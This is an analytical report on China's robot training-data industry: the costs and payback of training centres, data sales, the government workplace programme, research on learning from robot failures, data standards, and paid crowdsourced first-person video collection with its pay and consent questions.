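|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's example | 50 million | 100,000 | 100 yuan |
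| Liuzhou, with 100 robots recording 2 hours a day | 126 million | 60,000 | 420 yuan |
| Zigong, with 3 million entries of 36 seconds | 159 million | 30,000 | 1,060 yuan |
| Liuzhou, with 12 trainers recording 3 hours a day | 126 million | 10,800 | 2,300 yuan |

These amounts don't include wages, and the UBTECH contracts may not cover the buildings. Liuzhou may also have had more trainers at other times than Reuters saw. But the two Liuzhou rows show how much the amounts depend on staffing. A dozen trainers can't keep a hundred robots busy, and an idle humanoid loses value almost as fast as a working one.

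### How much a centre has to sell

CAICT, citing the business database IT Juzi, puts the full cost of a useful hour of robot data at about 275 yuan for a large operation, including wages, settings and wear on the equipment. At a small site, an hour can cost thousands of yuan.

To see how long the 50 million yuan takes to recover, the wear has to come out of the 275 yuan, or it would count twice. In CAICT's example, it is 100 yuan an hour over five years, which leaves 175 yuan in running costs. The centre pays this for every hour it records, but earns money only on the hours it sells. If *p* is the price of an hour and *s* the share sold, the yearly surplus is

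100,000 × (*sp* − 175)

and the number of years needed to recover 50 million yuan is 500 / (*sp* − 175). According to CAICT, robot data sell for several hundred to over a thousand yuan an hour, and complex recordings for more. The lowest price in the table, 340 yuan, is roughly what CAICT's three-year payback implies if running costs are 175 yuan.

| Share sold | At 340 yuan an hour | At 500 yuan | At 1,000 yuan |
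|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Three quarters | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Half | Never | 6.7 years | 1.5 years |
| A quarter | Never | Never | 6.7 years |

A payback time of more than five years means a loss, because the equipment will need replacing first. At 500 yuan an hour, the centre has to sell at least 55 per cent of its output to cover its full cost of 275 yuan an hour. The result also depends heavily on the cost estimate. The outlook would be better with CAICT's figure of several million yuan a year for running a site. It would be much worse with the HSBC analyst's estimate of 500 to 700 yuan an hour, since a centre with those costs could sell everything at 500 yuan an hour and still earn nothing towards replacing its equipment.

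Little public information exists on what share of their data the centres sell. The Beijing humanoid centre's early deliveries to outside customers came to about a quarter of the yearly capacity it sets aside for them, and the industry as a whole is unlikely to sell everything it produces. At 500 yuan an hour, the ten million hours that CAICT forecasts for 2026 would cost 5 billion yuan, more than twice the value of the humanoid orders that Morgan Stanley counted for 2025. Much of that output comes from companies recording for their own use, and some is recorded without robots and sells for around 100 yuan an hour.

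Unlike a factory, which can sell each product only once, a centre can sell the same recording repeatedly. If two buyers each take the same half of its output, it earns as much as if one buyer took all of it. This works best for standard datasets, because a company that orders recordings of its own production line will probably want to keep them from competitors. But a standard dataset gives no developer an advantage over the others once they all have it.

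The robot market can also change a lot in three years. The average price of a Kuavo fell 26 per cent in 2025, so a city that waited a year could have equipped the same hall for much less. By the time a centre has recovered its costs, data from working robots may have begun to replace the data it sells.

### Finding a buyer

The main customers for training-centre data are China's leading developers of robots and robot models, followed by universities and research institutes. Many of these developers also have their own collection sites. Liuzhou's plan to sell to factories therefore looks difficult. A factory that wants crates sorted needs a working robot, and recordings are of little use to it until someone has trained a model on them.

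Buyers and sellers also struggle to agree on a price. There is no common standard, and recordings differ in how the centre made them, which settings they cover and how well staff labelled them. Most Chinese data exchanges deal in general data and are poorly equipped to show samples of robot data or to limit how buyers use it.

In early 2026 the Jiangsu provincial data exchange listed an embodied AI dataset and sold it to a large AI developer in Shanghai. CAICT describes it as the country's first embodied AI dataset to trade this way. Exchanges in Beijing and Guiyang have begun listing similar data. The gripper company Lumos has opened an online "data supermarket" that sorts recordings by setting and task and shows prices. Baidu's cloud division has opened another with several robotics companies.

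Better marketplaces would still leave open the question of who owns the data. At a centre like Liuzhou's, the site, the robot's maker, the trainer and the regional government that paid for the equipment may all have a claim. This matters more for training data than for most products, because a developer who loses a dispute can't easily remove one set of recordings from a finished model. On its trading platform, launched in April 2026, JD.com tries to reduce the risk by attaching an identification code to the data and stating how the buyer may use it. That makes the terms of a sale clearer, but it can't show that the seller had the right to agree to them.

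Some centres are looking for buyers abroad. In May 2026 a branch of the sensor maker PaXini in a Tianjin free-trade zone exported a data product under local rules that list the kinds of data needing special clearance. The product contained no personal information and nothing that Chinese law classes as "important data". A recording of a gloved hand lifting a bottle should meet those conditions fairly easily, but a recording of a carmaker's production line, which could be worth more to a buyer, may not.

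CAICT advises centres not to rely on data sales alone. At first, they can also fund themselves through subsidies, study tours and performances. One centre in Sichuan supplies robot guides to a natural history museum in Chengdu and an ice festival in Harbin. Later, centres could charge developers to use their robots, rooms and computers, or test products before they go on sale.

For now, renting out a robot to dance may well bring in more than selling the data it records. A Chinese rental platform told Reuters that dancing robots cost $440 to $600 a day to hire, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 yuan. A robot that records two useful hours of data a day brings in 1,000 yuan if both hours sell at 500 yuan each. Rental income isn't secure either, because it depends on bookings and the daily rate has fallen from about $1,500 a year earlier.

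### The bubble warning and the reply to it

In November 2025, the month of the Fangchenggang contract, the National Development and Reform Commission warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. The commission, China's economic planning agency, rarely expresses such concerns in public. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making very similar robots and that the country had to stop these robots from flooding the market and crowding out real research. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) compares the situation to earlier overspending on shared bicycles and semiconductors, which often ended with smaller companies failing.

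At the same briefing, Li promised support for building training and testing facilities. The two positions are consistent if shared centres save 150 companies from each building their own, but harder to reconcile if the centres mainly provide those companies with business. UBTECH's accounts suggest that the centres have provided a good deal of business so far.

Defenders of the spending accept that much of it will be wasted. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Reuters that waste is "part of the discovery mechanism". In other industries, subsidies drew in far too many companies. Prices collapsed and most failed, but a handful became strong enough to compete worldwide. Lee also warned that overcapacity is "easy to start but hard to unwind".

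Suppliers can outlast the companies they were set up to serve, so if half of China's humanoid makers closed, the country would still have the motor factories, tooling and engineers. Low prices are already attracting foreign customers. Almost all the humanoid teams at RoboCup 2026, a robot football competition in South Korea, used Chinese machines, according to a manager at a South Korean robot maker. In earlier years, teams brought their own robots.

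One weakness of the analogy with electric cars and solar panels is that those products already worked when China expanded production. A surplus solar panel still generates electricity, so people will buy it at a lower price. A humanoid that sorts crates at a fifth of human speed may not be worth using on a production line even at half the price, particularly when a conventional robot arm does the job faster. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, told Reuters that the economics don't yet support widespread use.

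Robert Wu, who heads a market research firm in Shanghai, argues that the industry has to overproduce for a while before it can make robots that people want, because better robots need data and collecting data takes many robots. This is the best argument for centres like Liuzhou's, since it explains why a government might buy robots that aren't useful yet. But it holds only if the robots are recording data. Liuzhou had a hundred robots and a dozen people to steer them, so buying more robots would have added nothing to its output. If the aim is data, the money would be better spent on trainers, varied tasks and checks on the recordings.

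The recordings would also have to outlast the companies, as the motor factories would. Data from a discontinued robot are worth less, though developers can still use them in pre-training. Recordings with poor labels or uncertain ownership may be worth nothing. A government that pays for a centre could protect itself by requiring documented files that it has the right to pass on.

Nationally, the public money at risk is still modest. The $230 million that governments spent in the first half of 2026 is less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that one robot maker, Unitree, was worth when its shares began trading in August. If there is a bubble, most of the losses will fall on shareholders. But 126 million yuan is a lot to spend on one centre. Many founders and investors also expect the weaker robot makers to start failing in late 2026 or 2027.

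Training centres can't support the robot makers for long. UBTECH aims to build 10,000 full-size humanoids in 2026. CAICT counted 46 centres under construction or planned. If each ordered 100 robots from UBTECH, the total would be 4,600, less than half of that target. The company needs customers who want robots to do work, and its agreements with big foreign manufacturers are still at the trial stage. Airbus, for example, calls its purchase of Walker S2s for aircraft assembly an early test of the concept.

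## Hangzhou: moving robots from mock rooms to real workplaces

Robot makers such as UBTECH need customers with real work for robots, and a "robot school" in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has begun placing a few robots in jobs. Xinhua's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) reports that four of the 30 robots in the school's first class had jobs by late September, after more than two months of training. One is a guide at a museum in Hangzhou, another gives tours of the school, a third carries out inspections in a Nestlé workshop in Tianjin, and the fourth went to South Korea to play the piano.

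These jobs need little of what trainers record in mock kitchens and factories. A guide has to follow a route, avoid visitors and talk. An inspector has to move around machinery and point its sensors at the right places. Neither necessarily has to pick anything up. The pianist uses its fingers, but the keys are always the same distance apart and the piece doesn't change, so playing it is more like performing a dance routine than finding a cup behind a kettle.

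Chi (2026), in *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor*, says the placements are not exhibition stunts, and the Nestlé job sounds like ordinary factory work. But one of the four robots works for the school that trained it, and another is used for entertainment. Neither article explains what happened to the other 26.

Handling objects takes longer to teach. At a training centre in Xiong'an, a new city south-west of Beijing, an instructor told Xinhua that a robot needed more than 1,000 repetitions to learn to pick something up. Learning to pick up a piece of rubbish, stand upright and put it in a bin took another week.

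### Two hundred workplaces

The central government wants robots to learn such work where people already do it. In June 2026 the industry ministry launched a programme for this with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies.

Published accounts differ on which provinces have to take part. Xinhua reported in September that each provincial region must identify at least 20 sites, which would mean more than 600 across the mainland. But the ministry's explanation of the notice lists only ten provinces and cities: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Other places with a strong industrial base and many suitable workplaces may join. Guangxi, whose government bought the robots for the Liuzhou centre, is not on the list, although humanoids were already training in a Liuzhou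 vehicle factory in January.

China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* summarises what the ten have to do. Each must select at least 20 workplaces, covering at least two of three fields: industry, services and specialised work such as emergency response. Each participating central state company must select at least ten workplaces. Plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November. That left five months to install, train and test the robots, less than the six-month minimum for trials in the national scheme for care robots.

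At each site, the organisation that will use the robots forms a group with a robot maker and suppliers of models and parts. The group sets measurable targets and agrees in advance who will own the results. The user or an outside body then tests the robots' success rate, speed, safety and cost. If the robots pass, the province or state company is supposed to install them in similar workplaces.

Shanghai's application form defines a site narrowly, as a real unit of work such as one position on a production line or one service point. Applicants must change the workplace as little as possible and reuse what is already there, whereas the designers of a mock room can move a shelf to suit the robot. These rules also address robot makers' complaint that mock rooms lack the complexity of real factories.

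The programme's most quoted target is 10,000 robots. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports a goal of putting more than 10,000 humanoids into commercial use by the end of the year. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which follows the notice closely, gives a weaker goal of over 100 valuable applications and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. China could reach that capacity without having 10,000 robots at work. The programme also covers four-legged robots, which already do inspection work and are easier to place.

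The ministries promise to favour successful regions and companies in later policies, standards and projects. They also encourage leasing, payment by results and trials of robot insurance, which reduce the risk for the first users. Provinces are expected to add their own money. Shanghai announced in July that it would give up to 10 million yuan to real manufacturing sites that use such robots, according to China Electronics News (2026). Ten humanoids at the average 2025 price of Leju's Kuavo would cost a little over 3 million yuan, so the largest grants could pay for the robots and much of the work of fitting them into a production line.

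According to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026), the government is stepping in because robots need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to be the test case. A ministry can tell a state company to go first, but the company may then choose an easy site and report a success. Participants also have less than six months to prove that the technology is viable, according to Tian in *China fast-tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme*, which adds to the temptation to choose an easy site.

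### Half a millimetre and fifteen seconds

Each province or state company lists its sites on a form attached to the notice. The form's instructions prohibit vague names such as "industrial production-line training" and require measurable targets. Nearly identical sites proposed by several users count as one, so a province can't reach 20 by listing variations of the same box-carrying job. It may, however, count sites that its companies set up elsewhere.

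The form includes a sample entry, for a factory that tests battery packs before they leave the production line. A worker there plugs in and unplugs test connectors that carry several hundred volts, which can arc. The factory makes many kinds of battery in small batches, so conventional automation is difficult. The entry proposes ten humanoids, with these targets:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Recognising batteries' ports, cables and plugs | At least 98 per cent correct |
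| Position of the plug | Within 0.5 mm |
| Angle of the plug | Within 0.5 degrees |
| Time for each operation | 15 seconds or less |
| Success rate | At least 99 per cent |

The permitted error of half a millimetre is very small for a robot that works from camera images. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 resizes its images to 448 by 448 pixels (Ai, Amin et al., 2026). If an image shows an area 50 centimetres wide, each pixel covers 1.1 millimetres, more than twice the permitted error. A wrist camera that sees only 10 centimetres would reduce this to about 0.2 millimetres, but the hand and the plug may then block the view. The angle matters just as much, because if the plug is 5 centimetres long, a tilt of half a degree moves its tip by 0.4 millimetres. The robot will probably need to rely on touch for the last part of the movement, as with the USB plug in Shijingshan's touch training.

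The recognition and success targets are hard to reconcile. If the robot picks the wrong port in 2 per cent of cases, it can't succeed in 99 per cent of all cases unless it detects the error and looks again. If it doesn't, and the 99 per cent refers only to plugging in after correct recognition, the overall success rate is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent.

Even a true 99 per cent success rate would leave many failures. At 15 seconds per operation, a robot performs 240 operations an hour and fails 2.4 times on average. Ten robots fail 24 times an hour, or once every two and a half minutes. If a worker has to step in each time, the project has not fully achieved its purpose of removing workers from the high-voltage equipment. The robots' ability to recover from failed attempts by themselves therefore matters a great deal, but the sample entry sets no target for it.

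A factory can, however, check the entry quickly, which is a big advantage over the 95 per cent that Shijingshan announced. If a robot completes 300 operations without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is at least 99 per cent. At 15 seconds per operation, the test takes an hour and a quarter. The tester should repeat it on different days and with different battery models, because 300 operations on one model would prove little about the next.

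### How well robots do at work

Some of the best reported results come from a tablet factory in Nanchang, in Jiangxi province. According to Chi, eight of AgiBot's G2 robots test the tablets' sound, Wi-Fi and multimedia functions alongside human workers. Project managers say the robots work at 80 to 90 per cent of human efficiency and have run for more than 3,000 continuous hours. Shanghai could in principle count a site like this one because AgiBot is a Shanghai company, although Jiangxi is not one of the ten places in the programme.

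At 85 per cent of a person's speed, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does as much as two people on eight-hour shifts, so the Nanchang robots look commercially useful. That figure probably doesn't measure the same thing as the 20 per cent of human speed or output that staff gave for the robots in Liuzhou. Tablets are flat, rigid and nearly identical, and a test station can hold each one in the same place. The managers gave no success rate and didn't make clear how often a person has to help. The 3,000 hours could be the time each robot has run or the total for all eight, which would be only about 375 hours each.

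Other claims are harder to assess. Galbot says it has more than a thousand robots in factories belonging to companies such as Bosch, Toyota and the carmaker SAIC. At the battery maker CATL, its heavy-duty S1 robot moves loaded crates between stages of production. Zhu Kai estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical production-line jobs, which is fewer than 1,150 machines from all makers. Both figures could be right, because Galbot's total may include earlier deliveries, and a robot can be in a factory without doing a full job there. But if Zhu is even roughly right, production lines alone can't account for 10,000 capable humanoids by the end of 2026, and guides, inspectors and four-legged robots would have to make up most of the number.

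Robots that otherwise perform well still fail when small things change. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, one robot put objects away, folded clothes and loaded a washing machine. In a restaurant task, a robot of the same class failed to pick up a sausage because it was thinner than usual.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks the industry will reach a turning point when a general-purpose robot can do about 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar places from simple instructions. Wang expects that to take at least two or three more years. The standard in the battery entry is 99 per cent at one task in one place. A factory can use a robot that meets only the second standard, so the programme starts with individual workstations. A family would need a robot much closer to the one Wang describes, but even that robot would fail too often to handle hot drinks safely.

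### How a mistake becomes training data

A robot at work can record images, joint positions and commands, just as a robot with a trainer can. It can also record how the job ended. Reinforcement learning can use both failures and successes to estimate which actions tend to lead to success.

Suppose a robot making tea grips the kettle badly and spills the water two minutes later. Nobody tells the program that the grip was to blame. The program gives the last action of a successful attempt a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. It then estimates the value of each action as

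value = reward + *γ* × (value of the situation that follows)

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1, so that quicker successes count for more. Take *γ* as 0.9. If robots that hold the kettle by the middle of the handle reach a situation worth 0.8, that grip is worth 0.72. If a grip near the spout leads to a situation worth 0.3, it is worth only 0.27. Over many attempts, the spills bring down the value of the bad grip even though they happen much later. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the better one.

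A third kind of recording comes from human rescues, when a person sees the robot going wrong and takes over. The file contains the robot's mistake, the person's correction and the result. The correction is a demonstration at exactly the point where the robot needed one. But if the person saves the tea, the attempt ends in success, and the program could wrongly learn that the robot's mistake contributed to it.

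In *Learning while Deploying* (LWD), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning on 16 of AgiBot's two-armed G1 robots. This is the study CAICT cites for the benefits of updating a model with data from robots at work. Most of the researchers are at AgiBot. All the robots shared one model and worked on eight tasks. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer and moving misplaced items. The other four took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes in a box.

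The team first trained the model on successful demonstrations, then on stored data that included failures by earlier models and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways of going wrong. Then the robots practised for four hours, with people stepping in when necessary. The robots sent each attempt to a central computer, which kept updating the model and sending it back. In this stage, the program looked only one short chunk of movement ahead, instead of up to ten, to limit the problem of misplaced credit.

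For the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point if the robot completed it cleanly, half a point if it needed one retry or made a minor error, and 0 if it failed. The grocery scores are success rates. The table compares LWD with two other methods that use robots' own attempts.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger, which copies successful attempts and human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
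| RECAP, which learns from rated attempts in rounds | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LWD, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| LWD, after four hours of practice | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Performance on the long tasks rose by about a third, from 0.68 to 0.91, less than the nearly 50 per cent that CAICT reports. The largest gain on any single long task was 39 per cent, on the tea task.

Nearly half of the improvement came before the robots began to practise, from data the team already had, which is a good reason for centres to keep their failed recordings. The rest came from about 60 hours of robot time. In Wuhan, the 46 robots overseen by one manager together record more than that in a day. Practice is efficient because the robots spend it on situations that the current model gets into, including those it handles badly. But the team tested the robots on the same tasks they had practised, so the experiment doesn't show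 that 60 hours would prepare a robot for a new job.

The training method mattered as well as the data. Different robots can do well or badly from the same situation, and an average hides an approach that is rare but works. LWD keeps the whole spread of estimated values and relies less on the high ones when the spread is wide. When a single estimate replaced the spread, the long-task score after practice was only 0.78. A company that collects failures but trains on them poorly may gain much less than Wang and colleagues did.

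A step score of 0.91 is also too low for a finished product. If each step could only succeed or fail, a robot with that score would complete a seven-step task about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safety, which would be a serious gap for a robot that pours hot water or handles high-voltage plugs.

### Labelling good and bad work

Physical Intelligence found a simpler way for π0.7 to learn from mixed data. Ai and colleagues combined human demonstrations with test runs of earlier models, including failures and human interventions. They labelled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked where the robot made mistakes. During training, the model receives these labels along with the task.

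When the robot is working, the instruction always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent or so of recordings reached. Without the labels, the model would tend to average good and bad attempts.

To test this, the researchers trained one version without the labels and another without the robots' own test runs. Both did worse than the full model at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, especially in successes per hour. The robots' own data clearly helped, but how much the failures contributed is less certain, because the removed runs also included excellent work by specialist models, which π0.7 had learned to copy.

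The data for LWD and π0.7 came from the developers' own experiments and tests, where someone could reset the table and no customers were waiting, rather than from robots in commercial use. CAICT rates data from robots at work as the most expensive kind to collect, and expects it to remain scarce in the near term. Few robots are used in real workplaces, customers have safety rules, and companies have not settled how to transfer recordings from the customer's site to the developer. For now, CAICT considers such data better suited to testing and improving a model for particular jobs than to broad early training.

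The June programme could increase the supply. If ten robots on the battery line met the 99 per cent target, they would still record about 190 failures in an eight-hour shift, all in a real factory. The factory might not want to share the recordings, however, because the images could reveal how it tests its products. Under the notice, data should be shared in an orderly way, and each site's partners are left to agree on who owns what.

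### A data standard and a star rating

A new industry standard, YD/T 6771-2026, should make it easier for buyers to compare recordings from different centres. It sets quality requirements for embodied AI datasets and specifies how to evaluate them. More than 40 organisations drafted it, and Xinhua reported in September that it was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so centres need not follow it unless a customer or funder requires it.

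A companion standard, YD/T 6770-2026, covers how to test embodied AI. According to the People's Daily, it sets out how to arrange the test environment, choose tasks, run the test and calculate the results, both in simulation and in the real world. It was due to take effect on 1 June, a few days before the ministries announced the workplace programme. If provinces use it at their sites, a result of 99 per cent in Shandong should be roughly comparable to the same result in Sichuan.

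The draft five-star rating for training centres (2026-0074T-YD) covers a centre's mock settings, equipment, data handling, management and risk control. Assessors would also look at whether a general centre's data help robots across different industries and whether the centre serves the wider industry. For a specialised centre such as Qingdao's, they would look at how well it collects data, trains models and applies them in the most important steps of its trade. An industry alliance has begun promoting early trials of the rating and the data-quality standard.

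Much will depend on how the rating weighs these factors. Robots and rooms are easy to count, and a centre with a hundred humanoids and a dozen trainers could score well on equipment while producing very little. A fairer test would count how many robots end up giving tours after they leave the centre and how many reach their targets at sites like the battery line.

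## Suqian: recording people instead of robots

Most of the people who collect data for a project in Suqian, a city in Jiangsu province, don't use a robot, so counting robots would reveal little about it. The online retailer JD.com runs a "data-collection neighbourhood" there with the local government, Rest of World reports. Residents earn money by filming themselves doing chores. Staff at an elderly care centre and workers on a kiwifruit farm wear head-mounted cameras on the job. The recordings are first-person video, which papers call egocentric video, and show both hands at work.

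JD.com announced the plan in March 2026. It wanted 5 million hours of video within a year and 10 million within two, according to the news site Huanqiu. To get them, it would recruit over 100,000 of its own employees and up to 500,000 other people, including more than 100,000 residents of Suqian.

Shared among 600,000 people, 10 million hours is only about 17 hours each. Fewer than 2,800 people could record as much in two years if they each produced six usable hours a day, 300 days a year. The main benefit of recruiting so many people must therefore be the variety in their kitchens, workbenches and ways of holding a knife. That is a good reason to recruit them, because Lin and colleagues found that new places improve a model long after extra demonstrations in the same place have stopped helping.

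JD.com has published only a tiny part of this amount. In April it released EgoLive, a free dataset of 1,680 hours, according to CAICT, and its trading platform opened with 2,000 labelled hours, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*. The company may hold far more. But at the end of August, Cheng still wrote in *JD.com wants to build the infrastructure robots still lack* that JD.com aimed to collect the 10 million hours "over the next two years", although the two-year period had begun in March.

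The company also trains robots. Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026) shows technicians doing this at a separate JD.com site in Suqian, which opened in October 2025.

### Twenty yuan an hour

Gao Bo, a woman in her fifties in Shandong, films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. Rest of World does not name the company that pays her. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she said. The work lets her stay at home with her teenage son, and her flat is now spotless because she cleans it every day for the camera.

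At Gao's rate, JD.com would pay 200 million yuan for 10 million hours, about 60 per cent more than Guangxi's government agreed to pay for the robots and hardware in Liuzhou. Liuzhou's hundred robots would need more than 160 years to record that many hours, even if each recorded two hours a day.

Some people make a full-time living from this work. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, interviewed Wang Yanan, a former food-delivery rider who usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month. Wang can record more than 200 clips a day in a home. A client may want the same task in several places, so Wang folds clothes on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. Another company, Longyu Big Data, advertises 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month for working at home. One of its collectors, a mother of two, picks up building blocks and toy cars with a hand-held gripper while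 her children sleep.

The advertised rate can be misleading, because some companies pay only for usable footage. Maniformer, a data company that grew out of AgiBot, pays a basic 20 yuan per usable hour and up to 45 with bonuses, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (Yi, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. Maniformer also charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. A person who films for six hours at the basic rate and pays the lowest rent earns 101 yuan if Maniformer accepts all the footage. If it accepts half and the rent is 39 yuan, the person earns 21 yuan, or 3.5 yuan per hour of filming.

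Other workers are recorded in factories while they do their normal jobs. A seamstress whom Yi calls Zhang Li gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera, which she finds a little tiring. Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World that they work with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. Some factory owners are reluctant because they fear the equipment will slow people down. Carson Lin, a supplier in Dongguan, pays owners for the data and tells them that trained robots will one day work in their factories.

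Yi reports that many of Zhang's colleagues don't mind where the videos go, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what the factory told them. A factory in southern India had told Shoba Kirubakaran to wear a camera on three occasions before a reporter explained that the recordings were for training robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Her case is not evidence about Chinese factories, but it shows that workers who wear a camera without complaint have not necessarily agreed to its purpose.

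People can decide for themselves whether to film at home, but the camera also records children, visitors, letters and computer screens. Software can blur faces, but the kitchen has to stay visible because it is what the buyer wants. Daniel Wang, who paid 149 yuan for a robot and a housekeeper to spend three hours in his Beijing flat, told Rest of World that he was comfortable with the robot recording it. But people who pay to have a robot in their home are probably more relaxed about this than most. JD.com has said only that it will follow the law.

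### How a hand's path becomes a command

A robot can't use a video of Gao's hands directly. JD.com's EgoLive files contain only colour video, camera details, and motion-sensor readings of how the camera accelerates and turns, so software has to work out everything else a robot needs.

The first problem is that the camera moves with the wearer's head. Suppose the hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the camera, and is 35 centimetres in front of it after the wearer leans forward 10 centimetres. In the video, the hand has moved 5 centimetres closer to the camera, but in the room it has moved 5 centimetres forward, because the camera moved forward 10. Software calculates the camera's movement from how the background shifts, then adds it to the hand's movement in the picture.

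*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and two American universities, then expresses the wrist's movement relative to where it was at the start of each chunk. As with recordings from another make of robot, the receiving robot's own software finds the joint angles. For the fingers, a program marks 21 points on the person's hand and searches for the joint angles that bring a particular 22-joint robot hand closest to the same shape.

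The training data has to include finger movements. When the researchers trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. But fingers are hard to see because other fingers and the object block the view. Apple's researchers reduced this problem by recording with the company's Vision Pro headset, whose cameras track every finger joint during filming. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 829 hours of video, which cover 194 tasks from tying shoelaces to folding laundry.

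Even perfect tracking would not record force, because a hand resting on a jar lid can look the same on video as one squeezing it hard. The video also shows a human hand, whereas the robot's camera will show metal fingers. Ego2Robot, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team and several research institutes, addresses this difference in appearance by drawing a robot arm into the video.

A hand-held gripper avoids much of this work. The person does the job with a pair of mechanical fingers like the robot's, and a camera on the gripper films the same view that the robot's wrist camera will have. The equipment records the gripper's position and orientation and how far it is open. Some models, including Maniformer's, also record touch. But two mechanical fingers can't do everything a hand can. The file also contains no joint angles for an arm, so a person can easily record a movement that the robot can't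 make, such as reaching round the back of a fridge.

Gloves record all the fingers. The sensor maker PaXini, at its site in Tianjin, uses gloves that record the hand's position and the pressure on it at the same time. These gloves supply the touch data that video lacks, but they measure pressure on a human hand, and a robot with harder fingertips or fewer fingers would have to press differently to hold the same cup. Some gloves need a separate device to track the wrist. Zheng and colleagues attached trackers to the wrists for the part of their data that they recorded with gloves.

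PaXini's site should produce several hundred million data entries a year, according to CAICT. If that means 200 million entries of ten seconds each, about 300 people would have to record for six hours a day. That is possible in 12,000 square metres, but the entries may be much shorter than ten seconds.

### What each method costs

CAICT compares the methods in a table, shortened here. "Fit" is how hard it is to convert the data for a real robot.

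| Method | Cost | Can it grow? | Fit to the robot | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video | Low | Easily | Hard to convert | Understanding scenes and human behaviour |
| Grippers and gloves | Low | Easily | Hard to convert | Fine handling in many places |
| Motion-capture suits | Medium | Moderately | Moderate | Complex movements of the body or hands |
| Teleoperation | High | With difficulty | Easy | Matching a robot's own movement and force |
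| Robots at work | Highest | With difficulty | Easy | Real conditions, including failures |

The rating for grippers seems harsh when the robot has the same gripper and camera as the person, because little is left to convert, as CAICT explains elsewhere. The rating is reasonable for most humanoids, which have different hands.

Equipment accounts for part of the difference in cost. A head camera or gripper set costs tens of thousands of yuan, while a Kuavo humanoid cost over 300,000 in 2025. The payment company Ant Group has proposed an even cheaper set-up, with a smartphone on a bracket round the neck. China Mobile plans to give collectors in Chenzhou, Hunan province, 1,000 sets of grippers, touch gloves and head cameras, and expects a million hours a year from them, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. That is 1,000 hours a year per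 set, compared with the 600 CAICT assumes for a robot.

Filming people may cost much less than preparing the footage for training. An unnamed industry expert estimates that each hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), which took the figures from the newsletter ChinaTalk. If those figures were typical, an hour of human video would cost more than twice as much as an hour of teleoperation at a large site, and preparing JD.com's 10 million hours would cost at least 5 billion yuan.

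The expert's cost range probably isn't typical. Yi reports that data collected without robots sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so sellers would lose money on every hour they prepared at that cost. The expert may have had special orders with detailed labels in mind. The range is also the same as the HSBC analyst's estimate for teleoperation, so one of the accounts may have confused two costs.

CAICT warns that untrained collectors also produce a low share of usable data because they move awkwardly, misunderstand tasks, work in cluttered rooms and film the same scene repeatedly. A supervisor in a training centre can correct a trainer after the first bad recording, but Gao's mistakes may go unnoticed until someone checks the file.

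### Nvidia's 20,000 hours

Zheng and colleagues' EgoScale did the most to raise hopes for first-person video. It trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video from homes, shops, workshops and factories, covering about 6,000 tasks and 43,000 objects. The 829 hours from Apple's headset added more precise finger movements.

To measure the effect of the amount of data, they trained versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. Each version predicted the hand movements in 2,000 videos it had not seen. If *L* is the average squared error and *D* the amount of video, the results follow

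*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

almost exactly. The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a square. *D* is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

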